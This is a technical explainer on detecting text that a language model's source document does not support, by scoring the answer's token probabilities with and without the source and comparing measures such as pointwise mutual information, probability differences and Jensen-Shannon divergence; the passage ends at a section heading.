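# Detecting unsupported text by comparing a language model's predictions with and without the source document

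## Supported text, source documents and how a language model scores an answer

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. People use such models to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and draft replies from a customer's file, and the reader expects the text to be based on the source document. Often the model adds a name, a date or a reason that the document does not contain. One way to look for such additions is to compare the probabilities a language model assigns to a finished answer with and without the document in its input. The answer probably draws on the document if the document makes it much more probable, but it may have come from somewhere else if the probability hardly changes.

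The document may be a text that the user supplies or the result of a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then uses both to write its answer. In either case, the document is called the source, and the model that writes the answer is called the generator.

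### Support and truth

A statement is supported, or grounded, when the source states it or a reader can infer it from the source. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call this faithfulness and distinguish it from factuality, which concerns facts about the world. A correct fact that a model adds from its training is still unsupported. If a hospital record lists the wrong blood group and a summary repeats it, the summary is supported but false, and checking it against the record cannot catch the error. Bouke (2026) acknowledges in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that the method does not flag a sentence that faithfully follows a wrong passage.

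Some unsupported statements contradict the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a news article that dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and a summary that dates it to 2021. Other statements add something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. The same article mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, without naming a country, and a summary states that China has begun them. The claim may be true and even useful to a reader, but nobody can check it against the article. Most of the sentence follows the article, and only the word "China" makes it unsupported.

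Researchers often call contradictions "intrinsic hallucinations" and additions "extrinsic hallucinations". According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), "hallucination" first described text unfaithful to a source and later came to cover false statements about the world, whether or not there was a source. A "hallucination detector" may therefore test for unfaithfulness to a source or for factual errors, and results from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

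### Token probabilities and perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides, notes that the same next-token probabilities serve both to write new text and to compute the probability of a text that already exists. The second use relies on the chain rule of probability. For an answer of n tokens,

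p(answer | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × … × p(token n | input, tokens 1 to n−1).

Each token's probability depends on the prefix, meaning the answer tokens before it. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.04.

Multiplying many probabilities quickly produces a tiny number, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The three tokens above have log-probabilities of −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, which sum to −3.22, the logarithm of 0.04.

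The sum of log-probabilities falls as a text gets longer. Perplexity corrects for this because it is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token. Here it is 2.92, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) use a different formula in *ConSens*, a method for scoring answers to questions about a document. They average the inverse probabilities of the tokens, which gives 4.42 for the same text and makes a single improbable token affect the result more.

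As Bouke points out, perplexity measured with the source in the input cannot show whether a high probability came from the evidence or from what the model had learned in training. The second measurement, without the source, is meant to separate the two.

### Scoring the same answer twice

The model that assigns the probabilities is the scorer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the answer. Take the finished text and cut it into tokens once, so that both measurements apply to exactly the same sequence.
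2. Put the source, the question and the answer into one input and run the scorer over it. Record the log-probability of each answer token.
3. Remove the source, keep the question, and run the scorer again over the same answer tokens.
4. For each token, subtract the second log-probability from the first. The difference is the shift.

In both passes, the scorer assigns probabilities to the tokens of the existing answer and generates no text. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token at every position in its input, so the program can look up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the answer. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a software guide, describes the same technique for ordinary model tests, where the program inputs the question and a candidate answer as one text and keeps only the values for the answer tokens. The scorer predicts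 each token from the text before it, including the answer's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something quite different.

The question raises the probability of some words by itself, so it stays in both inputs to cancel out that effect. If someone asks what David Baker is known for, an answer that opens with "David Baker" is unsurprising with or without a document. The sum of the shifts over a text is called conditional pointwise mutual information. Some methods, including Bouke's, average the shifts over a sentence instead.

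### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. A source describes a pottery workshop that opened in 1987 and does not mention who founded it. The question is when the workshop opened and who founded it, and the answer gives the year 1987 and a founder called Moreno. For simplicity, "1987" and "Moreno" each count as one token.

| Token | Probability without source | Probability with source | Log-probability without | Log-probability with | Shift (nats) |
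|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 0.02 | 0.80 | −3.91 | −0.22 | 3.69 |
| "Moreno" | 0.04 | 0.03 | −3.22 | −3.51 | −0.29 |

Without the source, 1987 is one plausible year among many. With the source, it is forty times as probable, which raises the natural logarithm of its probability by 3.69. The name becomes slightly less probable with the source, so a detector would accept the year and flag the name. Summing the changes over the whole answer would give 3.40, and that high total would hide the unsupported name.

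Vankov and colleagues report a calculation of this kind for an answer that describes David Baker as a biochemist and computational biologist. With no source, the word "biochemist" had a perplexity of about 4,814 under their scoring model. A sentence about an American scientist who pioneered methods of protein design lowered this to 264, a shift of about 2.90 nats in log-probability. A sentence introducing David Baker as an English footballer raised it to about 234,000, a shift of −3.88 nats, so in this case the conflicting source made the word far less probable. A nonsense sentence about green ideas also raised the word's log-probability, by about 0.44 nats, which suggests that a small positive shift is weak evidence that a source supports the word.

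The Baker example also shows why dependence and support need separate names. The shift measures dependence, which is how much the scorer's probability for a word changes when the source is present. Support is a relation between two texts that a person has to judge. The sentence about protein design does not contain the word "biochemist", and a shift of 2.90 cannot establish whether the word can be inferred from that sentence.

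How much a source raises an answer's probability can differ greatly from how well it supports the answer. If a source names Paris as the capital of France and the answer repeats this, the scorer might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 without the source and 0.97 with it. The shift is only 0.02, even though the source fully supports the answer. Conversely, a source about pottery makes words about kilns and glazes more probable in general, including in statements it does not support. Bouke therefore treats the shift as an empirical signal of dependence, not as a definition of support. Removing a passage also shortens the input and changes the position of every later token, so part of any shift may be unrelated to the passage's content.

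### Which models can serve as scorers

The scorer can be a different model from the generator. Vankov and colleagues scored answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. Bouke used six scorers, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and none of them had written the answers under test. Using a separate scorer makes it possible to check the output of a commercial model whose internal workings are unavailable. However, the shift measures how the source changes the scorer's predictions, which may differ from how it changed the generator's. The generator may have copied a date from the source that the scorer already knew, or recalled from training a fact that the scorer could find only in the source. The scorer must also be good at using a source, since a model whose predictions did not depend on the source would show no shift for any answer.

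In practice, the main constraint is access to probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities on request. That figure probably overstates how many could act as scorers, because it covers tokens the model writes, whereas scoring a fixed answer requires probabilities for text in the input. According to NVIDIA's guide, the endpoint must be able to echo the input back with a log-probability for each token, and chat endpoints are unsuitable.

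The leading commercial models mostly do not return the log-probabilities this method needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log-probability settings from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. The evidence for Google is weaker. A user's post on a developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the values while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. Log-probabilities make it easier for a competitor to train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and O'Reilly's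 *Don't Blame the Model*, a critical commentary, links such restrictions to this practice.

None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One program for running them has an option that returns log-probabilities for every input token, according to *Additional Outputs*, part of its NVIDIA manual. Running the scorer locally may also give steadier numbers. Chauvin and colleagues found that hosted models return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests, partly because other users' requests run on the same hardware at the same time. Such noise might obscure a shift as small as −0.29, though it would not obscure one of 3.69.

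### Other ways to look for unsupported text

The simplest alternative reads the model's confidence from its token probabilities in a single pass. This takes little computation, but an unsupported sentence can be as fluent and probable as a supported one, and Kim and colleagues found that existing detectors react more to answers that express doubt than to confident errors. Another approach samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a warning. It takes more computation and misses errors that the model repeats every time. Neither method tests whether the answer depends on the source. A verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge whether a source supports a statement. The best verifiers are more accurate than the two-pass comparison, but they need labelled training data or a large model. The two-pass comparison changes the source and measures the effect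 on the probability of a fixed answer. It needs no training or labels to compute a score, but someone still has to decide how low a score must be to cause concern.

### Thresholds, F1 and AUC

That decision is a choice of threshold, and the detector flags every sentence whose shift falls below it. In an invented example, two unsupported sentences have shifts of −0.3 and 0.9, and three supported sentences have shifts of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.7. A threshold of 1.0 flags three sentences, including both unsupported ones, so recall (the share of unsupported sentences that are flagged) is 1. One of the three flags is a false alarm, so precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 0.67. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.80. A threshold of 0 flags only the sentence with a shift of −0.3, which raises precision to 1 but lowers recall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67.

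The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids the choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. The five sentences form six pairs of one unsupported and one supported sentence. The unsupported sentence has the lower shift in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

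Unlike AUC, F1 depends on how common unsupported sentences are. In Bouke's main test set, which deliberately mixes equal numbers of clean and flawed answers, 534 of 4,191 sentences are unsupported, or about 13%. On this set, a detector that flags 80% of unsupported sentences and 20% of supported ones would be correct in roughly 37% of its flags and have an F1 of about 0.5. In answers where only 2% of sentences are unsupported, the same detector would be correct in about 8% of its flags and its F1 would drop to 0.14, even though its ability to rank sentences would be unchanged.

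## The measures: pointwise mutual information, probability differences and divergences

A detector applies a threshold to one number per sentence, and there are several ways to compute that number from the two scoring passes. One is the shift, which researchers usually justify as a form of mutual information. Other researchers subtract plain probabilities, or compare the scorer's predictions for every possible word at a position instead of only the word that appears in the answer. Different measures can rank the same two words in opposite orders.

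### From mutual information to the shift

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two outcomes occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. For outcomes x and y,

PMI(x; y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ].

If x and y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if x and y occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if they do so less often.

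Now let x be the answer and y the source. The question affects both, because it influences what a model writes and which documents a search returns. Conditional PMI therefore takes the question as given in every term:

PMI(answer; source | question) = log [ p(answer, source | question) / (p(answer | question) × p(source | question)) ].

By the product rule, p(answer, source | question) = p(source | question) × p(answer | source, question). The factor p(source | question) then appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

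PMI(answer; source | question) = log p(answer | source, question) − log p(answer | question).

Pointwise mutual information is the log-probability the model gives the text with the source minus the log-probability it gives the text without it. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to score a chatbot's reply against a document. In both passes, the model is given the dialogue so far instead of a question.

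The definition is symmetric in answer and source, so in theory the same quantity also equals the gain in the source's log-probability when the answer comes first. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, measure both directions and combine them, reasoning that a faithful summary should also make its source easier to predict. A real language model may give different values in the two directions, because it predicts text in order and a source followed by a summary is a different text from a summary followed by a source.

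The chain rule splits conditional PMI by token. Each of the two log-probabilities is a sum over the answer's tokens, and the terms pair up by position:

PMI(answer; source | question) = Σ over t of [ log p(token t | source, question, tokens 1 to t−1) − log p(token t | question, tokens 1 to t−1) ].

Each bracket is the shift of one token, and is also a conditional PMI given the question and the prefix. Not every faithfulness score can be split by token in this way, as Nandwani and colleagues note. The split lets a detector score every word, phrase or sentence in an answer with two passes over the whole answer. However, both inputs include the prefix, so a token's score reflects only what the source adds to the words before it, which complicates the scoring of long answers.

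### Why the question stays in both inputs

Suppose that a program leaves the question in the input with the source but drops it from the other one. The result then contains an extra term:

log [ p(answer | source, question) / p(answer) ] = log [ p(answer | source, question) / p(answer | question) ] + log [ p(answer | question) / p(answer) ].

In the pottery example, the source raises the log-probability of "1987" by 3.69 nats. If the word had a probability of 0.0001 without the source or the question, the mismatched comparison would give 8.99 nats, with 5.30 of them due to the question. This comparison would make any answer that responds to the question look well supported.

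Dropping the question from both inputs causes a different error. Nandwani and colleagues give the example of a document that says people can create a free Social Security account. A user asks whether the account is free, and the chatbot replies "Yes, of course." The document supports the reply only as an answer to that question. Without the dialogue, adding the document hardly raises the probability that the scoring model assigns to those three words.

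They measured the effect on BEGIN, a set of 11,059 chatbot replies labelled by people, who judged 23.3% of them fully attributable to the document. Keeping the dialogue in both inputs raised the F1 for recognising such replies from 0.643 to 0.697 and the AUC from 0.861 to 0.907. Most of the gain was in recall, which rose from 0.704 to 0.818, as one would expect if the version without dialogue misses replies like "Yes, of course." F1 rose by 0.12 on one of the three datasets in BEGIN and by about 0.04 on the other two.

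### Three measures on the same numbers

The shift in log probability is a log ratio, since subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio. The plain difference subtracts one probability from the other without taking logarithms. Both measures use only the probabilities of the token that appears in the answer.

A divergence uses the scorer's whole next-token distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next. Let P be the distribution with the source, Q the distribution without it, and M their average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from M to P is

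KL(P ‖ M) = Σ over tokens w of P(w) × log [ P(w) / M(w) ],

and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of two such terms:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The table applies the three measures to four invented changes. The scorer's vocabulary has only three words here, and A is the word in the answer.

| Change | Without source (A, B, C) | With source (A, B, C) | Log ratio for A | Difference for A | JSD |
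|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word gains | 0.001, 0.500, 0.499 | 0.020, 0.490, 0.490 | +3.00 | +0.019 | 0.005 |
| Common word gains | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.69 | +0.40 | 0.086 |
| Common word loses | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −0.69 | −0.40 | 0.086 |
| Other words trade places | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.310 |

The log ratio is much higher for the rare word than for the common one, because the rare word's probability rose twentyfold. The other two measures reverse the order, because only 2% of the probability moved in the rare word's case. A rare name or figure is often the part of an answer that most needs checking, which favors the log ratio. Jia and colleagues chose it because it magnifies changes in low-probability tokens, and earlier work had linked such tokens to unfaithful content. However, a word can have a large log ratio and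 still be very unlikely with the source, as the rare word is at 0.020.

Jia and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each log ratio by e raised to the token's probability with the source, a weight between 1 and 2.72. In the table's examples, the rare word then scores 3.06 and the common one 1.54, so the rare word's score is about twice the common word's instead of more than four times. Equal gains and losses also no longer cancel, since the common word that loses probability now scores −1.03.

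The log ratio and the plain difference keep the sign of the change, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not. It is 0.086 whether the source doubles the probability of A or halves it. The last row of the table shows a worse problem for a detector. Suppose the answer names the founder as Moreno, the scorer expected Smith, and the source says Ortega. The source has changed the scorer's predictions a great deal without raising the probability of Moreno. Bouke treats a small change in the predictions as the warning sign, so a large divergence here would count as evidence that the source supports the name. He suggests a signed version of his method to distinguish relying on a passage from contradicting it. In his tests, the divergences detected unsupported sentences less well than the plain shift.

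In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) study how easily a prompt changes a model's answer. They average the log ratio over every possible answer, weighting each by its probability with the added text. This average equals KL(P ‖ Q), where P and Q are the model's answer distributions with and without that text, and it cannot be negative. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) object in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* that it shows the size of a change but not its direction. Their score measures movement towards a chosen target answer. Its simplest form is the answer's probability with the added text minus its probability without it, which ranges from −1 to 1. They tested the score on 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement, such as that Brazil's official language is French. Scores were generally higher when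 the model adopted the false answer, but some were high even though the model's top answer did not match the statement. Checking only whether the top answer had changed would miss those cases.

If the scorer generated the answer itself, with the source in its input and each token sampled from its own probabilities, the formula used by Du and colleagues gives each position an expected shift of KL(P ‖ Q), which is zero or more. Such text has a positive shift on average even if it contains invented details. When the scorer and the generator are the same model or closely related models, a positive total is therefore only weak evidence that the source supports the text.

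Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, use measures of this family to find words in a translation that depend on earlier sentences. In one of their examples, the French translation of a question about whether "they" are at the hotel uses the feminine "elles" when the model has the preceding sentences and the masculine "ils" when it does not. They keep the translation made with the earlier sentences and score it again without them, as a detector does with an answer and its source document. They warn that a token's probability is likely to differ between the two passes even when the model's top choice stays the same, so small non-zero values are normal.

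### When the measures are zero, and why the divergence stops at ln 2

If the source leaves the next-token distribution at a position unchanged, so that P = Q, all three measures are zero there. The log ratio is log 1 = 0, and the difference is 0. The average M also equals P, so every logarithm in the divergence is log 1. If every position in a sentence or answer is unchanged, the sum and mean of its scores are also zero.

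The converse holds only for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The log ratio and the difference can be zero even when the rest of the distribution changes completely, as in the last row of the table. Bouke concludes that a non-zero value proves only that the change in input changed the scorer's predictions.

The divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.693, because M is half of P plus half of Q. M(w) is therefore at least P(w)/2 for every token w, so the ratio P(w)/M(w) is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. KL(P ‖ M) is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most ln 2. The same argument applies to KL(Q ‖ M), and the divergence is the mean of the two.

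Bouke's proof uses an equivalent description of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A fair coin is tossed, and a token is drawn from P if it lands heads and from Q if it lands tails. The divergence is the amount of information the token provides about the toss. It can't exceed one bit, or ln 2 nats, because a fair coin toss contains only that much information. It reaches this maximum when P and Q have no token in common, because the token then always identifies the result of the toss.

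The limit keeps one extreme token from dominating an average, which can easily happen with the log ratio, but it does not make the score more accurate. Like the log ratio, KL(P ‖ Q) has no upper limit. For the last row of the table it is 1.46, more than twice ln 2.

### The limit on how much a source can add

The shift has an upper limit of its own, and this one matters more for detection. No probability exceeds 1, so log p(answer | source, question) is at most 0, and therefore

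shift ≤ −log p(answer | question).

However clearly the source states an answer, the shift in the answer's log-probability can be at most −ln p, where p is the probability the scorer gives the answer without the source. This limit is 0.051 nats when p is 0.95, 0.69 at 0.50, 3.91 at 0.02 and 6.91 at 0.001. The shift has no lower limit, because a contradicting source can push the probability arbitrarily close to zero. The same upper limit applies to each token, given its prefix.

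Switching to another measure does not help when the model already considers a word likely without the source. If the source raises the word's probability from 0.95 to 1, the difference is only 0.05 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.018. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same limit for their score, which is only slightly positive when the model already favoured the target answer.

The meaning of a shift of 0.02 therefore depends on the word's limit. With a limit of 3.91, the source could have made the word much more probable but did not, whereas with a limit of 0.051, the test could hardly have detected support even if it existed. The pass without the source already provides the limit, so a detector could report it next to the shift and mark low-limit words as untestable instead of suspicious.

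The effect is probably strongest for well-known subjects. Du and colleagues define a susceptibility score, the average of KL(P ‖ Q) over many added texts, which measures how easily text can change a model's answers about a given person or place. The score cannot exceed the entropy of the model's answers without added text, which is low when the model is nearly certain. They built 122 kinds of question, each with 50 real and 50 invented names, and looked closely at one Pythia model. Names that were more frequent in its training data, or better connected in a database of facts, had lower susceptibility. A detector that relies on the shift may therefore have the weakest signal when an answer concerns a famous subject.

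One component of the score by Jia and colleagues avoids the ceiling. It compares the summary's probability given the source with its probability when a copy of the summary itself is also in the input. If the source already makes the summary probable, adding the copy raises that probability very little. For example, if "Paris" has a probability of 0.97 with the source and 0.99 with the copy added, the difference in log probabilities is −0.02, close to the best possible result. An invented name that goes from 0.03 to 0.99 gets −3.50. However, this component also counts the scorer's own knowledge as support. If the source never mentions France's capital and the scorer still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the result is −0.04, nearly as good as when the source supports the word.

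### Support without dependence, dependence without support

A source can support a word even when the scorer's prediction of that word doesn't depend on the source. In the earlier Paris example, the shift was only 0.02 because the scorer had already learned the fact in training. The question can have the same effect. If someone asks why the workshop that opened in 1987 later closed, and the answer repeats the year, the scorer can copy "1987" from the question with or without the source. Removing the source then changes the year's probability little, even if the source confirms the year.

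Dependence does not guarantee support either. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple factual questions, each preceded by a text that did not contain the answer. Words from that text became more probable as answers even when they made no sense. A statement that bananas are white inside raised the probability of "white" for the inside of a mango, and a single random word such as "Promotion" raised its own probability. The probabilities of these words usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and could grow by a factor of 10 to 100, which is a shift of 2.3 to 4.6 nats. The shift for the supported year in the pottery example was similar, at 3.69 nats.

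The topic of a source can also raise the probability of words that the source does not contain. Niu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. On its own, the sentence drew completions such as "love" and "football." After a statement that Russia's primary language is Russian, "Spanish" became the top completion. The statement made clear what kind of answer the sentence called for, but it gave no information about what Argentinians speak. A detector based on probability shifts would still tend to accept "Spanish" as supported, which is correct as a fact about Argentina, but in another case the accepted word might be false.

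A contradictory sentence can also gain probability if it repeats enough of the source's wording. Suppose the source says that the workshop opened in 1987 in a disused mill, and the answer repeats the sentence but gives the year as 1978. In an invented scoring, "disused" gains 5.0 nats, "mill" gains 2.5, "1978" loses 3.0 and the other words don't change. The whole sentence gains 4.5 nats although it contradicts the source. A program that looked at individual tokens could still detect the loss at the year.

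A source can sometimes raise the average log-probability per token of a sentence that contradicts it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put an opinion from a values survey into the input, followed by a question on another subject, and scored the opposite opinion as the reply. In 20 models from four families, the opposite opinion's mean log-probability per token rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 nats in the smallest models and by 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. They attribute the trend to larger models being better at picking up a text's topic and style. The gain from repeating an opinion verbatim mostly shrank with model size, for example from 3.91 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. Using a larger model as the scorer may therefore reduce the effect of copied wording somewhat but make it more likely that unsupported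 text scores well because it shares the source's topic.

Liu and Chu also traced much of the copying effect to between 2% and 4% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Switching these heads off cut the average gain of a repeated sentence from 2.02 to 1.11 nats per token, while accuracy on questions without added text fell by only a few points. A scorer could use a model with these heads switched off, but the gain of a correctly copied date may well depend on them too. The experiments concern wrong answers to questions, so they do not show whether this change would improve a detector.

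### An estimate made by one model

The mutual information between a source document and an answer depends on the scorer. For pairs of common words, such as "Hong" and "Kong", it is nearly a property of the words themselves, because anyone can count how often each occurs in a large collection and how often they occur together. But a particular fifty-word answer has usually occurred only once, so the scorer's probabilities have to replace counted frequencies.

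In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) call their measure conditional *cross*-mutual information to distinguish it from true mutual information. It is the average increase in a translation's log-probability when the model also has the surrounding sentences. Such measures equal true mutual information only if the models reproduce the underlying probabilities perfectly, and no existing model does. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure from whole collections to single sentences and words, where errors in the scoring model's probabilities are less likely to average out.

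At a minimum, the same model should score the answer in both passes. Otherwise, the difference in scores would mix the effect of the source with differences in the models' design and training. Fernandes and colleagues therefore trained a single translation model on inputs with and without earlier sentences. They checked the measure against test sentences in which the right pronoun or word choice depends on what came before. The measure tended to be higher where the model chose correctly only with the earlier sentences, but the correlation was modest, between 0.21 and 0.37.

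Different scorers produce values on different scales. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) compares translation models of different sizes and for this reason relies mainly on the sign of the measure. A detector cannot rely on the sign as easily, because topic alone can make a shift positive. It therefore needs a threshold, which has to be chosen again when the scorer is replaced.

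### Mutual information between source and question

PMI also has a use before there is any answer to check. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compute it between the retrieved documents and the question:

PMI(question; source) = log p(question | source) − log p(question).

A high PMI means that the documents make the question more probable. The hypothesis is that the model is then more likely to answer correctly, and that the log odds of a correct answer rise linearly with the PMI. This follows from two assumptions. Given the documents, knowing the correct answer should not change the question's probability, and if the answer is wrong, the question should be as probable as it would be without any documents.

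As ordinary statements about probability, the two assumptions are hard to reconcile. The question's probability given the documents must be a weighted average of its probabilities for correct and incorrect answers, so the PMI must be zero unless the documents make the correct answer certain before anyone asks the question. The derivation is best treated as motivation, and the evidence for the claim has to come from the experiments.

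Liu and colleagues gave several open models the same documents in different orders, because models often overlook a relevant document in the middle of a long input. The models mostly answered more accurately when the order had a higher PMI. With 20 documents per question from the NQ-Open dataset, Llama 3 8B answered 52.1% of questions correctly in the order with the highest PMI and 46.9% in the order with the lowest. The gap was smaller for most models trained to follow instructions, and slightly reversed for one of them with 30 documents. On ELI5, a dataset of questions that need longer answers, the differences were small and sometimes went the other way.

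The program can compute this PMI without knowing the answer, so it can also use the PMI to choose the order of the documents. On a sample of 500 NQ-Open questions, a Mistral model averaged 62.9% accuracy over random orders and reached 65.2% with the highest-PMI order. Putting the document with the answer first would have given 69.2%, but that requires knowing which document it is. In a timing test, scoring the orders took 0.8 seconds and writing an answer took 10 seconds.

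None of this detects unsupported text, because the formula does not include the answer. A careful answer and an invented one to the same question therefore receive the same value.

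## Why long and multi-token answers are hard to score

The two-pass comparison is easiest to interpret when a claim rests on a single token, like the year in the pottery example, but most claims are longer. A name can take up five tokens and an answer several hundred. Because both passes include the answer's earlier tokens, many tokens in a well-supported answer have shifts close to zero, and the result depends heavily on how a detector combines these shifts.

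### Earlier tokens give later ones away

Suppose an answer repeats a five-token name from the source, and the source raises the probability of the first token from 0.001 to 0.6, a shift of 6.40 nats in log probability. After the first token, the model can predict the rest of the name even without the source, so the probability of each of the other four tokens rises only from 0.97 to 0.99, a shift of 0.02 nats. A detector that flags every token with a shift below 0.5 nats would accept the first token and wrongly flag the other four.

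A lower threshold would not solve the problem, since a token that starts at a probability of 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 nats. Now suppose the generator invents another five-token name, whose first token has a shift of 0 and whose other four again have shifts of 0.02. The first tokens of the two names are easy to tell apart, but the other four have the same shifts in both names. If each token of one name is compared with each token of the other, 16 of the 25 pairs are ties, and the AUC is only 0.68 (a tie counts as half).

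The shifts add up to 6.48 nats for the supported name and 0.08 for the invented one, so a detector can separate the two by summing the shifts over each whole name. To do this, it has to identify where each name begins and ends. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, adds up the log-probabilities of the pieces of each word, which helps with long words but does not combine the scores of a first name and a surname.

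Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar pattern in real answers. They used RAGTruth, a public set of model answers with unsupported spans marked by people, and recomputed the next-token scores of the four open models that had written some of the answers. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, separated the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the span, every measure they tried had an AUC only slightly above 0.5. Snel and Oh scored each answer in a single pass, so they did not measure the shift itself. Their result suggests that most of the evidence is at the start of a span, although the strength of the first token's signal varied a lot between answers.

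However, the decisive token sometimes comes after the first. A scorer may split "1987" into "19" and "87", and "19" is likely for any modern workshop, so the source matters mainly for the second token. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025), a method that ranks search results by how much each raises a model's confidence in a known correct answer, gives extra weight to the first three tokens because they often carry the core of the answer. It raises the probability of each of these tokens to the power 0.48, compared with 0.40 for the rest, so they get only 20% more weight. Its experiments do not test whether this weighting helps.

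The prefix also affects later sentences. If the answer repeats the year 1987 three sentences later, the scorer can copy it from the earlier text. The source might then raise its probability only from 0.90 to 0.97, a shift of 0.07, compared with 3.69 at the first mention. As the answer grows, the prefix also gives the pass without the source more information about the source's topic, so supported words probably shift less near the end of a long answer than at the beginning. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal states with and without the source, and subtracts an estimate of the influence that reaches a token through earlier answer tokens.

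### Sums grow with length, and means hide short errors

Adding up shifts works for a single name but is a poor way to compare answers of different lengths. A supported answer of ten tokens with a mean shift of 1.0 nat has a total of 10 nats. A completely unsupported answer of 200 tokens reaches the same total if the topic it shares with the source raises each token's log-probability by 0.05.

Dividing the total shift by the number of tokens removes the advantage of long answers but makes short errors hard to detect. In a 100-token answer, for example, 95 tokens might have a mean shift of 1.0, while the five tokens of an invented name have no shift. The answer's mean would then be 0.95, and ordinary differences in wording between two supported answers could easily change the mean by more than 0.05. Even if the source contradicted the five tokens and lowered the log-probability of each by 3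 nats, the mean would still be 0.80.

Unsupported spans are usually only a few words long. Itkin counted 13,277 separate spans in RAGTruth's 17,790 answers, with a median length of 5 words and a mean of 9.4. Only 10.5% were a single word, and 9.2% were longer than 20 words. Snel and Oh, who counted the models' own tokens instead of words, report medians of six to eight tokens, depending on the model. When Itkin divided answers into four groups by length, the shortest group averaged 62 words and the longest 203, so a five-word error makes up about 8% of a short answer and 2.5% of a long one.

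The same trade-off affects ordinary confidence scores. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied systems in which a small model answers the easy questions and a larger model answers the hard ones. When they summed the small model's token log-probabilities, the system tended to send questions to the larger model if the small model's answer was long, regardless of its quality. When they averaged the log-probabilities, it tended to do so if the answer was short. Both methods could also hide a few very uncertain tokens among many predictable ones.

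*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports similar trends for Llama 3.1 8B in translation, mathematics and summarisation. Uncertainty rose with length when measured by the probability of the whole text but fell when measured by perplexity, so dividing by length reversed the trend instead of removing it. Taking the difference between the scores with and without the source may cancel part of such a trend, because both scores cover the same tokens. It is unlikely to cancel all of it, because the source improves predictions less as the prefix grows.

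### Unsupported claims become part of the prefix

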